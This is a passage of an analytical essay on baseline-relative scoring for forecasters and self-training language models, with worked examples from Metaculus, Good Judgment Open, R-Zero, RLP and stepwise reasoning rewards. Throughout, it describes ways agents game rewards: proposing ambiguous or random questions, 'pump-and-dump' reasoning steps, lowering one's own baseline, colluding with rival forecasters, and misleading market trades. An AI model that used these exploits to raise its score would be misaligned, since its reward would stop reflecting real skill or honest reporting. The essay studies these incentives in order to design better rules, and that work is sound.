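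If the solver guesses at random and makes only ten attempts, a question about a coin toss earns R-Zero's proposer 0.75 on average and passes the filter 89 per cent of the time. The solver then trains on whichever guess won the vote. Under Absolute Zero's formula with eight attempts, the coin toss earns 0.50, and a random draw from four equally likely answers earns 0.65, almost the highest possible expected reward. These figures depend on the guesses varying, because a solver that always calls heads would earn the proposer nothing.

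Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If a question has two reasonable readings and half the solver's attempts follow each, R-Zero gives the full reward and keeps the question. Huang and colleagues say that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and that their filter improves quality by removing such questions. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter only removes questions on which fewer than three in ten answers agree. Unless the agent has information about how the question will be settled, a well-informed baseline would be as uncertain as the agent about which reading will count, so subtracting the baseline's score leaves no expected gain.

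Defenders of difficulty rewards can reply that checkable answers remove many of these questions. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that run without errors and give the same output when run twice, so the result isn't open to interpretation. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), the proposer has to build its questions from recorded links between facts, which makes unanswerable or incoherent questions less likely even as the questions get harder.

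These checks are incomplete. A program that prints the result of a coin toss will give the same output on two runs half the time. A program can also scramble a number through many arithmetical steps, so that its output never varies but a solver that cannot carry out the steps has to guess. Requiring two runs to agree would also wrongly exclude some discoveries. In C the answer is yes nine times in ten, so two runs of the experiment would disagree 18 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues exclude random programs to keep checking simple and hope to include them later. Many experiments outside a computer cannot be repeated at all.

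Penalties for bad questions can backfire. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a proposer to write questions that require web searches and a solver to answer them. The share of questions that passed validation rose from nearly zero to about half by the end of training. But when the proposer received a negative reward for formatting errors, it stopped producing valid questions and training collapsed. The solver's score kept rising for a while, but only because it was overfitting to a pool of old questions.

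Small changes to the formula also matter. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, uses 4s(1 − s) but adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the solver's eight attempts when estimating s. If all eight attempts fail, the estimated success rate is 0.1 and the question still receives a reward of 0.36. Absolute Zero would give it no reward. Tempo-Zero must therefore rely on its other rewards, including one for matching the evidence in the video, to discourage impossible questions.

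Other recent systems supplement or replace the difficulty reward. *CasePlay* (2026) writes medical questions from case reports and adds a quality score, because questions of similar difficulty can require very different reasoning. The solver itself assigns this score, given the intended answer and reasoning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) calls uncertainty an "indirect and often unreliable proxy" for teaching a model when to use tools.

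Zhao and colleagues originally define the proposer's reward as the model's expected improvement after training on the question. This definition uses the model before training as the baseline, so a question about a coin toss would earn nothing, because practice cannot improve the guesses. The formula 1 − s is a substitute that takes less computation, because it needs only a few attempts at each question and no extra training to measure the improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) moves back towards the original definition by replacing 1 − s with a reward that depends on where a question moves the solver.

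## What do forecasting platforms show about question choice?

Forecasting platforms have dealt with a milder version of the problem of self-chosen questions for years. Members of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public websites, state probabilities for events such as elections, wars and technical advances, and can answer as many or as few questions as they like. They can look for questions with obvious answers on the site's list, although they can't invent such questions themselves.

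### The two Metaculus scores

Metaculus gives every forecast a Baseline score and a Peer score, both of which start from the log score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares the forecast with chance, meaning a forecast that gives every possible answer the same probability. The scale runs so that copying chance earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. With N possible answers, those two conditions give

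100 × [1 + ln p(y)/ln N].

For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 × [1 + log₂ p(y)], which is 100 times the fee that later writers credit to I. J. Good.

The Peer score compares the forecast with everybody else's on the same question:

100 × [ln p(y) − the average of ln pⱼ(y) over the other forecasters j].

Suppose three members answer one question.

| Member | Probability of yes | Baseline score after a yes | Baseline score after a no | Peer score after a yes | Peer score after a no |
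|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 84.8 | −232.2 | 53.1 | −144.5 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 48.5 | −73.7 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| Carla | 0.4 | −32.2 | 26.3 | −68.5 | 124.2 |

Peer scores add up to zero whichever answer turns out to be correct, because each forecaster's lead over another is the other's deficit. Baseline scores don't have to add up to zero, so everyone can do well on an easy question.

The Baseline score therefore keeps much of the reward for easy questions. It would average 92 points for experiment A, 0 for B, 53 for C and 92 for D. If all the other members gave the sponsor's baseline forecast, the Peer score would average 0, 0, 37 and 64. Among questions that Metaculus had resolved by November 2023, the median Baseline score was 17 on yes-or-no questions, and the median Peer score was 2 on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions combined.

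Metaculus keeps both Baseline and Peer scores because it wants to reward two kinds of member. When it announced the system, Metaculus explained that one leaderboard adds up Baseline scores, which favours people who answer many questions, and the other averages Peer scores, for people who research a few questions deeply. In a document on its design decisions, Metaculus says it wanted a score that members could reliably raise with time, effort and skill. It regards the Peer score as the natural way to compare people with limited time, who may not answer the same questions.

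The designers first ranked members by their plain average Peer score, but the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. The designers then required at least 30 questions, and all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. The designers reported these results without publishing figures, but the results are what one would expect if luck matters more in short records.

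Metaculus settled on a rule that divides the sum of a member's Peer scores by the number of questions answered or by 40, whichever is larger. Members with fewer than 40 questions therefore gain by answering any question on which they expect a positive score, while those with 40 or more gain only from questions on which they expect to beat their own average. A member with ten questions averaging 30 has a ranking score of 300/40 = 7.5, and an eleventh question worth only 5 points raises it to 7.6. A member with forty questions averaging 20 who adds one worth 10 points falls from 20 to 810/41 = 19.8. Metaculus acknowledges that this may discourage strategic members from answering some questions. It has considered letting members declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it will count. That would remove the reason to avoid those questions, but members would then openly choose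 which questions they are judged on.

Joining a question late also lowers a member's average. Metaculus scores a forecast for every moment it stands and counts the time before a member's first forecast as zero. Somebody who joins halfway through and earns 20 points throughout the second half therefore receives 10. Another idea in the design document is to weight each question by the share of its open period that the member's forecasts covered. The member with forty questions averaging 20 would then still average 20 after joining a forty-first halfway through and earning 20 points throughout the second half.

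### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open ranks its members by a relative Brier score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes the calculation: take the member's average daily Brier score, subtract the average of the crowd's median daily score, and multiply by the share of days on which the member had an active forecast. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, write this as

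(1/T) × the sum, over the member's active days, of (member's Brier score − median Brier score),

where T is the number of days the question was open. The platform uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a negative result means that the member beat the crowd.

Schuler and colleagues imagine a question that is open for two days and resolves yes. Two members forecast a 0.75 probability of yes, one starting on the first day and the other on the second. Two others forecast 0.25 with the same timing. The daily Brier score is 0.125 for a forecast of 0.75 and 1.125 for a forecast of 0.25, and the median is 0.625 on both days.

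| Forecast | Active on | Relative Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Both days | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | Second day only | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | Second day only | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | Both days | 0.50 |

They object to the last two rows. Both members were equally wrong, but the one who forecast a day earlier, when less was known, ranks lower. Their alternative gives errors more weight as the question nears its end and scores every day without a forecast as the worst possible error, a Brier score of 2. A member who knew nothing would then do better by entering one half on every question, for a score of 0.5, than by leaving any blank.

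Under the platform's rule, a member who does not take part scores zero, so anyone who expects to do worse than the median should stay out. Sempere and Lawsen criticize forecasting platforms in general for this incentive. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to aspiring superforecasters, "Focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off", and reply that people who need particular questions answered gain nothing from a forecaster's skill at finding other ones. They concede that a relative score may lead forecasters to use their attention well. The sponsor does not need any particular question answered, so for the sponsor that is the purpose of the score.

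Good Judgment Open also reports each member's average raw Brier score, which gives a much worse incentive. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p), on the scale from 0 to 1, should avoid every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.16 should answer only questions with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. Any forecast they make between 0.4 and 0.6 will worsen their average whatever happens, because the best possible score for such a forecast is above 0.4² = 0.16.

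Sempere and Lawsen also state that Good Judgment Open's relative score is improper and that the effect is large. This can happen because the score is divided by T, the number of days the question is open, and a question closes as soon as the event occurs. Suppose a question lasts at most two days, with a 20 per cent chance of the event on each day. The honest forecast on the first day is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the event happens on the first day, T is 1 and that day's forecast counts fully. Otherwise T is 2 and it counts half. The weight on a yes is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.28 and the weight on a no is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, so the best report is 0.28/0.60, or about 0.47. The honest forecast no longer gets the best expected score because the weight depends on the result, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the unused days as zero and dividing by the full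 scheduled length. Its example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can close early only with a yes.

### Copying the crowd and finding stale forecasts

In the Metaculus example, Ben earned a positive Peer score whichever way the question ended, although he only held the middle position. A fourth member who copied his 0.7 would score 10.3 after a yes and 13.5 after a no. These points arise because subtracting the average of the others' logarithms makes the geometric mean of their probabilities the baseline. For the three members, the geometric means are 0.632 for yes and 0.262 for no, which add up to only 0.894. A newcomer who divides both means by 0.894 and enters the resulting 0.707 for yes scores 11.2 after either answer, without knowing anything about the question. If the three had agreed, the means would have added up to 1 and the newcomer would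 have scored zero. The Peer score therefore gives copiers the most points on the questions where members disagree most.

The platform's own crowd forecast, the Community Prediction, benefits from the same effect. It is a median of the members' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus says its Peer score is positive because, like most aggregates, it is less noisy and less biased than most of the forecasts in it, and it updates more often. That claim is about the average result, because the arithmetic guarantees a positive score only for a mean, not for a median. If two members say 0.1 and a third says 0.9, the median is 0.1, which scores −73 if the answer is yes.

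Before the Peer score, Metaculus used a Relative score, which measured a forecast against the median. Metaculus's page on that system describes a bot that always entered the median and scored exactly zero on every question. The median was hard to beat, and most members had negative scores. Metaculus says that many found this demoralising and that it discouraged them from entering tournaments, though it gives no figures for either effect. Changing the baseline made the platform more welcoming, but it also let forecasters earn points by copying the median.

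Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster's Brier score with the median score, so copying the median forecast gains little. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median Brier score is the Brier score of the median forecast, so copying that forecast earns zero. With an even number, the platform averages the two middle scores, and a forecaster who enters the midpoint of the two middle forecasts gains slightly when they differ.

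How high a Metaculus member could rank by copying the community forecast is largely a matter of opinion. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on the platform, judged that a new member who always entered the community median could reach the top 100 within a few months under the old points system. Nobody reports having tried it. They also checked the track records of the top ten and found at least one member who did worse per question than the community forecast, and so owed the position to answering many questions. They think that members who enter the median with small adjustments may do no harm, since those adjustments can still improve the community forecast.

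Metaculus's main defence is to hide the Community Prediction when a question opens, usually for two or three days but sometimes for weeks in a tournament. In its older tournaments, a member's prize also depended on coverage, which is the share of the time a question was open that the member had a forecast in place. The hidden period could account for half or all of that coverage.

Hiding the crowd's forecast does not help once it has gone stale. On Metaculus a forecast stands until its owner changes it. Suppose everyone forecasting a question entered 0.5 in the spring and forgot about it, and news in the autumn raises the probability to 0.95. A member who reads the news and enters 0.95 can expect a Peer score of 49.5 while the others stay at 0.5. If a fifth of the question's life remains, that averages to 9.9 points over the whole question. As in experiment D, the member profits from reading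 something the others haven't. The better forecast is useful to the platform's readers, but the score doesn't measure foresight. Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes the problem worse, because members who copy the crowd on many questions rarely return to update, and their old entries make the average slower to change. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that counts only each member's last forecast before the hidden period ends, which it says would not reward finding stale questions.

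### Do better forecasters choose different questions?

Most of the evidence so far is proofs, worked examples and designers' impressions. Several studies have measured what people do, but they have more often measured how many questions people answer than how easy those questions are.

Merkle and colleagues, who had complained that proper scores don't account for question choice, tested whether the choices themselves carry information about skill. They had already applied item response models to a geopolitical forecasting tournament in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. In their 2017 paper, they extended a recent model of this type to include each person's choice of questions, and compared it with a simpler one. They found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones, and concluded that selection data can improve on ability estimates based on forecasts alone.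 A platform using their model could therefore treat participation as a sign of skill. If it also published the rule, members could raise their estimated ability by answering more questions, which the paper counts as a possible benefit.

By contrast, people who answered more questions in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified superforecasters, tended to be less accurate. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) found a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions answered and worse accuracy among 515 forecasters, each of whom had made at least two forecasts on ten or more questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of 743 participants and 199 events from the same project, found a correlation of only 0.07 in the same direction. Both analyses compared each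 forecast with other people's on the same question, so harder questions can't easily explain the result.

A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between people, and one of 0.07 for half a per cent. Atanasov and Himmelstein's results may differ from those of Merkle and colleagues because the two studies measured ability differently, or because Atanasov and Himmelstein left out casual participants. Effort per question seems to matter more than the number of questions. In the sample of 515, people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that none of these relationships establishes causation.

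Their review also includes a more direct measure of how well people choose which questions to skip. In a 2022 study by Bennett and Steyvers, some questions had no correct answer. People who skipped more of these questions had better Brier scores elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.46, one of the stronger behavioural signs of skill in the review. An agent that can recognise such questions won't waste effort on them under any scoring rule.

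When a forecaster skipped a question, the Good Judgment Project gave them their group's median Brier score for it. A forecaster's total was therefore the sum of the medians for all the questions, plus their own score minus the median on each question they answered. The sum of the medians was the same for everyone in the group, so the leaderboard ranked people by the sum of these differences. A forecaster who expected to beat the median on a hard question could not gain by skipping it.

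People's relative accuracy was fairly stable even though they chose different questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each person's questions into two halves and adjusted for how others did. Accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on the other. Scores relative to a crowd therefore seem to measure a lasting trait, at least over the roughly 40 questions that a typical person in the sample had forecast more than once.

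### Free choice against assigned questions

None of these studies controlled who chose their questions and who didn't. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) controlled this in two experiments with novices recruited online, reported in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*. In the first, 307 people ranked 25 questions on economics, politics and conflict by how much they wanted to forecast them. Everyone then received their own top three, but half were told that the selection was random. The two groups were almost equally accurate. Since both groups got the questions they wanted, this tested only the effect of feeling that they had a choice.

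In the second experiment, another 270 people picked three questions from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with a menu of three had no choice. Menu size made no detectable difference to accuracy, although people with larger menus said they knew more about their topics beforehand.

The experiment is also a small test of whether people seek out easy questions. Participants received $8, and the most accurate tenth shared a bonus of $500. Widmer and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score without subtracting a baseline, so a participant with 25 questions to choose from could have improved their score by picking familiar subjects or questions with near-certain answers. Apparently few managed to do either. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Its participants were also beginners in a single session of about an hour, so their behaviour is weak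 evidence of what an agent would do if it answered thousands of questions and learned from every score.

The result was different for general-knowledge questions. Widmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bennett and others in which crowds whose members chose their own questions gave more accurate combined answers than crowds whose members were assigned questions. They suggest that people can tell whether they know a fact but are much worse at telling whether they can predict an event.

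AI forecasters have mostly not chosen their own questions. ForecastBench assigns them, and so did the Kalshi study of ten models. Their results show which questions were worth answering, but not which ones the models would have picked. Most of the ForecastBench entries that Dominus compared with the market price did worse than the price, so they would have scored higher relative to the market if they had answered nothing. The five models that bet on Premier League football could skip any match, but they still lost money on average.

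### Prizes for rank

A proper relative score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the highest expected score, and in a contest they may want to finish first instead. Suppose a large tournament has one prize and one question left, and the forecaster in second place is 30 Peer points behind the leader. Both believe that the probability of a yes is 0.6, and the leader forecasts 0.6. If the second forecaster does the same, the gap stays at 30 points and the leader wins. If the second forecaster says 0.85 instead, a yes gains 35 points on the leader, which is enough to win, and a no loses another 98. The exaggeration lowers the second forecaster's expected score by 18 points but raises the chance of winning from zero to 60 per cent.

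In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen complained that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, which they said encouraged members to distort their probabilities. Subtracting a baseline can't prevent this. If every contestant has the same baseline on a question, it cancels when one compares their totals, so the ranking is the same as with raw scores.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each member's total Peer score, with nothing for a negative total. It says that squaring encourages members to forecast every question and to start early, and that the method is "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. One can check this. Let T be the total that a member expects from the other questions, and let Y and N be the points that a report would earn after a yes and after a no. If the member's result barely affects the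 other totals, the report with the highest expected prize satisfies

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)] × (T + Y)/(T + N).

Suppose a member believes 0.9 when everyone else says 0.5. If she expects 1,000 points from other questions, her best report is 0.92. If she expects 5,000 points, it is 0.904. Even in the first case, exaggerating adds less than 0.1% to her expected prize, so Metaculus's description is fair for members who have forecast on many questions. When a member's total is small, the last factor is far from 1 and the incentive to exaggerate is strong.

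Rank can matter even without a cash prize. The Good Judgment Project invited the top 2 per cent of each group to work as superforecasters the following season, and Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment recruits from the top 2 per cent on Good Judgment Open. A member just below such a cut-off is in the same position as the forecaster who was 30 points behind.

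## Can an agent lower the baseline it is measured against?

Subtracting a baseline preserves the incentive to forecast honestly only if the agent cannot affect that baseline. An agent that can affect it can raise its score either by forecasting better or by making the baseline forecast worse. How it could make the baseline worse depends on who sets it, which could be the agent itself, a copy of the agent that changes during training, rival forecasters or a market.

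### The agent's own first forecast

A sponsor with no other baseline might ask the agent for one forecast before the work starts and another when it is finished, and pay for the improvement. Suppose the agent believes 0.9 all along but first declares 0.01. When it later states 0.9, its expected improvement is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82 nats.

That is more than ten times the reward for experiment C, even though the agent has learned nothing. A first declaration of 0.0001 would raise the figure to 7.96 nats, and under the log score the possible gain has no upper limit. The Brier score caps the expected gain at 0.81 for an agent that believes 0.9, but first declaring 0.01 still gives an expected gain of 0.79, about five times the reward for C.

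The sponsor can remove the gain by scoring the first forecast too. With b as the first forecast and p as the final one, the agent receives

S(b, y) + [S(p, y) − S(b, y)] = S(p, y).

The declaration of 0.01 has an expected log score of −4.146 nats, which cancels the later profit and leaves −0.325, the same as the agent would get for saying 0.9 once. This is the raw log score, so the agent gains nothing from the fraud, but the baseline no longer affects the total and experiment A is again the best choice. A sponsor who assigns the questions can accept this, because the agent cannot choose A instead of C.

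If the agent chooses its own baseline, the sponsor can't fix the problem by changing the scoring formula. Suppose everybody knows that an event is 90 per cent likely. The agent can say 0.5 at first and 0.9 later, just as an honest agent would if it began unsure and then learned that the event was likely. The event happens equally often in both cases, so any formula that uses only the two forecasts and the result must pay both agents the same on average. To tell them apart, the sponsor needs a baseline that the agent did not set.

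Some methods for training language models use a similar before-and-after comparison. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward depends on how much more probable a known correct answer becomes. *RLPR* (2025) subtracts the probability of the correct answer without reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. It reports that this limit stabilises training. But reasoning that is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.3 then receives an average reward of 0.15 instead of 0, because losses count as zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such rewards, adds that the subtraction does not show that the reasoning caused the improvement.

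*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) uses two models. One writes a plan for the next chapter of a book, and a separate story generator predicts the real chapter with and without the plan. The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers the generator's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts each word. According to the survey, the generator is frozen, meaning that training does not change it, so the planner cannot lower the baseline. The planner can still increase its reward by exploiting the generator's weaknesses.

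### Rewards for each step of reasoning

When a sponsor rewards improvement after every step, each step sets the baseline for the next. Suppose the log-likelihood of the correct answer is −1 before the model starts reasoning, −3 after one step and −1 after another. The two changes, −2 and +2, add up to zero, as they should, because the model ended where it began. But if the sponsor rewards only the increases, the model earns 2, and it can earn 2 more by lowering the likelihood and raising it again.

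Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this pattern "pump-and-dump" and prevent it with a historical watermark, which is the highest log-likelihood reached so far. Let ℓ₀ be the model's log-likelihood for the correct answer before any reasoning, averaged over the words of the answer, and let ℓₖ be the same quantity after step k. The watermark starts at h₀ = ℓ₀, and step k earns

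gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁), after which hₖ = max(hₖ₋₁, ℓₖ).

A step therefore earns something only if it sets a new record, and the rewards add up to the highest value reached minus ℓ₀.

| Log-likelihoods | Sum of differences | Sum of increases only | Watermark reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, −3, −1, −3, −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1, −0.4, −2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last row shows a drawback of the watermark. The model came close to the answer, and further reasoning then left it worse off than when it started, but it keeps the full reward for its best point. Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for getting the final answer right.

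The watermark also favours long chains of reasoning. If the steps achieve nothing and the log-likelihoods fluctuate independently around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 0.1, two steps earn 0.085 on average and ten earn 0.159. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the reward depends on the highest of several noisy values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains have more chances to set a record by luck, and that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the correct answer more likely.

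The starting value ℓ₀ remains a weak point, because it comes from the model in training and a lower start leaves more room for records. Training removes part of this advantage by comparing eight attempts at the same question with their average, so a shift that raises all eight rewards equally has no effect. But ℓ₀ is also a threshold, and an attempt that never exceeds it earns 0. If three attempts reach at best −0.5, −1.2 and −2, they earn 0.5, 0 and 0 from a start of −1, and 2.5, 1.8 and 1 from a start of −3. Training can distinguish the two weaker attempts only with the lower start.

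For questions about pictures, Wang and colleagues use another baseline, the log-likelihood of the correct answer when a blank image replaces the real one. They multiply the rewards for progress and correctness by a factor that rises with the gap between this baseline and the log-likelihood with the real image. The factor is 0.38 with no gap and 0.99 with a gap of 1 nat. They intend this to discourage guessing from the question's wording, but a model could also widen the gap by giving the correct answer a lower likelihood when the image is blank.

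In tests with models of about 3 billion parameters, the full method beat training on correct answers and format alone on all eight datasets, by 2.2 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers trained on broader data and tested on other benchmarks, the full method raised the average from 63.9 to 65.1 per cent on text and from 54.2 to 59.0 on pictures. Models of 7 billion parameters gained 2.7 points on text and 1.8 on pictures. Every figure comes from a single run, so Wang and colleagues make no claim of statistical significance. With only the watermark and format rewards, the smaller models averaged 63.0 on text and 52.1 on pictures, below the models trained on correct answers. None of these comparisons tests the watermark against a simple sum of differences.

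### A baseline that learns with the agent

If the baseline is a frozen copy of the agent from before training, the agent can't manipulate it later, but will soon outperform it. The agent then gets credit for everything it has learned since the copy was made, on every question where that knowledge applies. Updating the baseline as the agent improves avoids this, but may let the agent lower the baseline.

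Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, chose a compromise. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In RLP, the model first writes a short thought c about what might come next. If x is the token that actually follows, the thought earns

r(c) = ln p(x | text so far, c) − ln b(x | text so far),

where p is the model's prediction after thinking and b is the prediction of a baseline that does not think. This is the baseline-relative log score. The baseline is a slowly updated copy of the model. It starts out identical, and after each training step its parameters become 99.9 per cent of their old values plus 0.1 per cent of the model's new ones.

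Hatamizadeh and colleagues reject a frozen baseline because the model would drift too far from it for the comparison to be useful. They also reject a baseline that follows the model without a lag, because the reward would shrink towards zero and encourage "degenerate strategies". With their setting, the starting model still has half the weight in the baseline after 693 steps. Some of their experiments lasted only 200 steps, when it still had 82 per cent, so the baseline in those runs was close to frozen.

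With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, RLP raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary training on the same amount of text raised it to 30.9. After identical further training, the RLP model scored 42.5 and the conventionally trained one 39.9. Thinking takes a lot of computation, so another comparison matched the computation by using 35 times as much text for ordinary training, which scored 38.0 against 43.4 for RLP. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 61.3 with RLP and 42.8 without it, though the lead shrank to 2.8 points after further training. On one set of competition mathematics problems, RLP initially lowered the score from 70.6 to 57.2.

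It is doubtful whether the baseline had anything to do with these results. For each passage, the model writes several thoughts, 16 in most of the experiments, and training makes the better ones more likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the thought's "advantage", which for a group of G thoughts is

A(c) = [G/(G − 1)] × [r(c) − average r in the group].

All the thoughts in a group concern the same passage and the same next token. The baseline is computed without the thoughts, so ln b(x) is the same for the whole group. It is included in every reward and therefore in the average, so subtracting the average cancels it. The table shows three thoughts scored against two very different baselines.

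| Probability of the next token after the thought | Reward if baseline is 0.5 | Reward if baseline is 0.1 | Advantage with either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.916 | 0.693 | −1.040 |
| 0.4 | −0.223 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.470 | 2.079 | 1.040 |

This conclusion follows from Hatamizadeh and colleagues' equations, though they do not draw it themselves. They treat the reward as a constant when they adjust the model, and the baseline affects the adjustment only through the reward. Training should therefore produce the same model if the baseline is frozen, if it has no lag, or if there is no baseline at all. Wang and colleagues make the general point that this kind of comparison removes any shift shared by all attempts at a question.

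One experiment in the paper seems to contradict this. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four update speeds for the baseline, which kept 99, 99.5, 99.9 or 99.95 per cent of its old values at each step. The averages were 38.8, 39.2, 39.5 and 39.2, which they describe as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak at their chosen setting. If the software follows the published equations, those differences can only be due to chance, and chance could produce a spread of 0.7 points when there is only one figure per setting.

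Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a little more evidence in *BOW*. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a simplified version of RLP's reward and a frozen baseline. Averaged over ten reasoning benchmarks, the models scored 69.6 and 66.9 per cent, compared with 69.7 and 67.1 before training. Freezing the baseline did no obvious harm, but the reward did no obvious good either, and the models and training texts were different from those in RLP. Shen and colleagues' own method uses the prediction made without reasoning as an anchor and penalises reasoning that leads to a very different prediction. That penalty varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, so it does not cancel.

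Because of the cancellation, RLP does not train the model to cheat by lowering its baseline. A lower baseline adds the same amount to the reward of every thought about a passage, so training never favours the thoughts that lowered it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead argue that the baseline only gets worse if the model does, and a worse model earns less. That argument is incomplete, because the model could get worse at predicting without thinking, which sets the baseline, while still predicting well after thinking.

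This protection would disappear if the model could choose its own passages, which RLP prevents by picking one token at random from each document. Suppose the model could choose between an easy passage, where thinking raises the next token's probability from 0.9 to 0.95, and a hard one, where thinking raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. The raw log score is higher for the easy passage, at −0.051 against −0.693 nats. The baseline-relative score is higher for the hard one, at 1.609 against 0.054 nats, as intended. But if the model without thinking gave the easy token a probability of only 0.05, the easy passage would score 2.944 nats, more than the hard one. A model that chooses between questions can therefore have an incentive to lower its baseline, even if the baseline is harmless when the model chooses only between thoughts.

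### Rivals who cooperate

A sponsor can keep an agent from controlling its own baseline by measuring it against rival forecasters. In 2004, D. M. Kilgour and Y. Gerchak proposed competitive scoring rules, which work like Metaculus's Peer score but can use any proper score. Because the payments add up to zero, the sponsor needs no budget.

The sponsor must charge rivals for bad forecasts, because otherwise they can profit by colluding with the agent. Suppose the sponsor pays the agent for beating a single rival and pays the rival a fixed salary. The rival can agree to forecast 0.01 instead of 0.5, which raises the agent's expected reward in C from 0.37 to 3.82 nats, and the two can split the gain. Under a competitive rule with two forecasters, the rival would lose exactly what the agent gained, so they would have nothing to split.

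With three or more forecasters, some can profit at the expense of the rest. In the Metaculus example, Anna said 0.9, Ben 0.7 and Carla 0.4. Together Anna and Carla scored −15.4 points after a yes and −20.3 after a no. If they had both agreed to say 0.71, the geometric mean of their forecasts after rescaling, their joint score would have been 1.4 after a yes and −3.4 after a no. They would have gained 16.9 points either way, all of it from Ben. They could then divide their points so that each received what an honest forecast would have earned, plus a share of the gain. S. Chun and R. Shachter showed in 2011 that forecasters with different beliefs can always make such an agreement, under ordinary proper scores as well as competitive ones.

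The sponsor loses information, because two independent opinions have become one. Adding more honest forecasters increases the gain from cooperating. A cooperating pair gains 16.9 points against one outsider and nearly 34 against a very large number, because each cooperator then counts for less in the other's baseline. Keeping forecasters anonymous to each other makes such agreements harder, but it also stops them from sharing evidence that would improve their forecasts.

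### Traders who mislead the market

Paying forecasters in sequence removes the profit from that kind of agreement. The market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, uses the previous trader's forecast as the baseline. If Anna and Carla trade one after the other, their joint reward depends only on the forecast before theirs and the second trader's forecast, so they earn nothing extra for reporting the same opinion twice.

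The rule also deals with an agent that sets its own baseline. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.01 and then to 0.9, and the outcome is yes. The loss on the first move cancels the extra gain on the second, so the trader scores ln(0.9/0.5), the same as if it had gone straight to 0.9. This is the same defence as scoring the agent's first forecast too, but here the sponsor sets the opening forecast, so the reward is still relative to a baseline. Lowering the forecast first can help the trader only if someone else trades between its two moves.

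Suppose a clinical trial will succeed with probability 0.9 if the dose is adequate and the doctors have enrolled the right patients, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The two conditions are independent and each has probability 0.5, so the market opens at 0.3. Dora knows whether the dose is adequate, and Paul knows whether the patients are the right ones. Dora trades first, then Paul, who takes the current forecast at face value, and then Dora again. She learns what Paul knows from his trade and uses her second trade to correct any remaining error.

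| Dora's first move | Expected profit if the dose is adequate (nats) | Expected profit if it is not (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast (0.5 or 0.1) | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| No trade | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| The forecast she would make if the opposite were true | 0.087 | 0.627 |

If the dose is too low, Dora's best move is to raise the forecast to 0.5. When Paul knows that the doctors have enrolled the right patients, he concludes that both conditions hold and raises it to 0.9, and Dora then earns a large reward by lowering it to 0.1. Paul will stop believing her if she does this often. But waiting also earns her more than honesty would, without deceiving him. Even if Paul knows that Dora always waits, his best trade is the same, and she still profits from withholding information that would have improved his forecast.

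The result depends on how the two pieces of information interact. In Dora and Paul's market, each is worth more when combined with the other. Suppose instead that the event is a coin toss that has already happened, and each trader has a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time whether the coin landed heads or tails, with independent errors. Trading honestly first then earns 0.193 nats, waiting earns 0.126, and lying loses 0.079 even if the other trader believes the lie. The hints overlap, so a trader who waits lets the other collect most of the reward.

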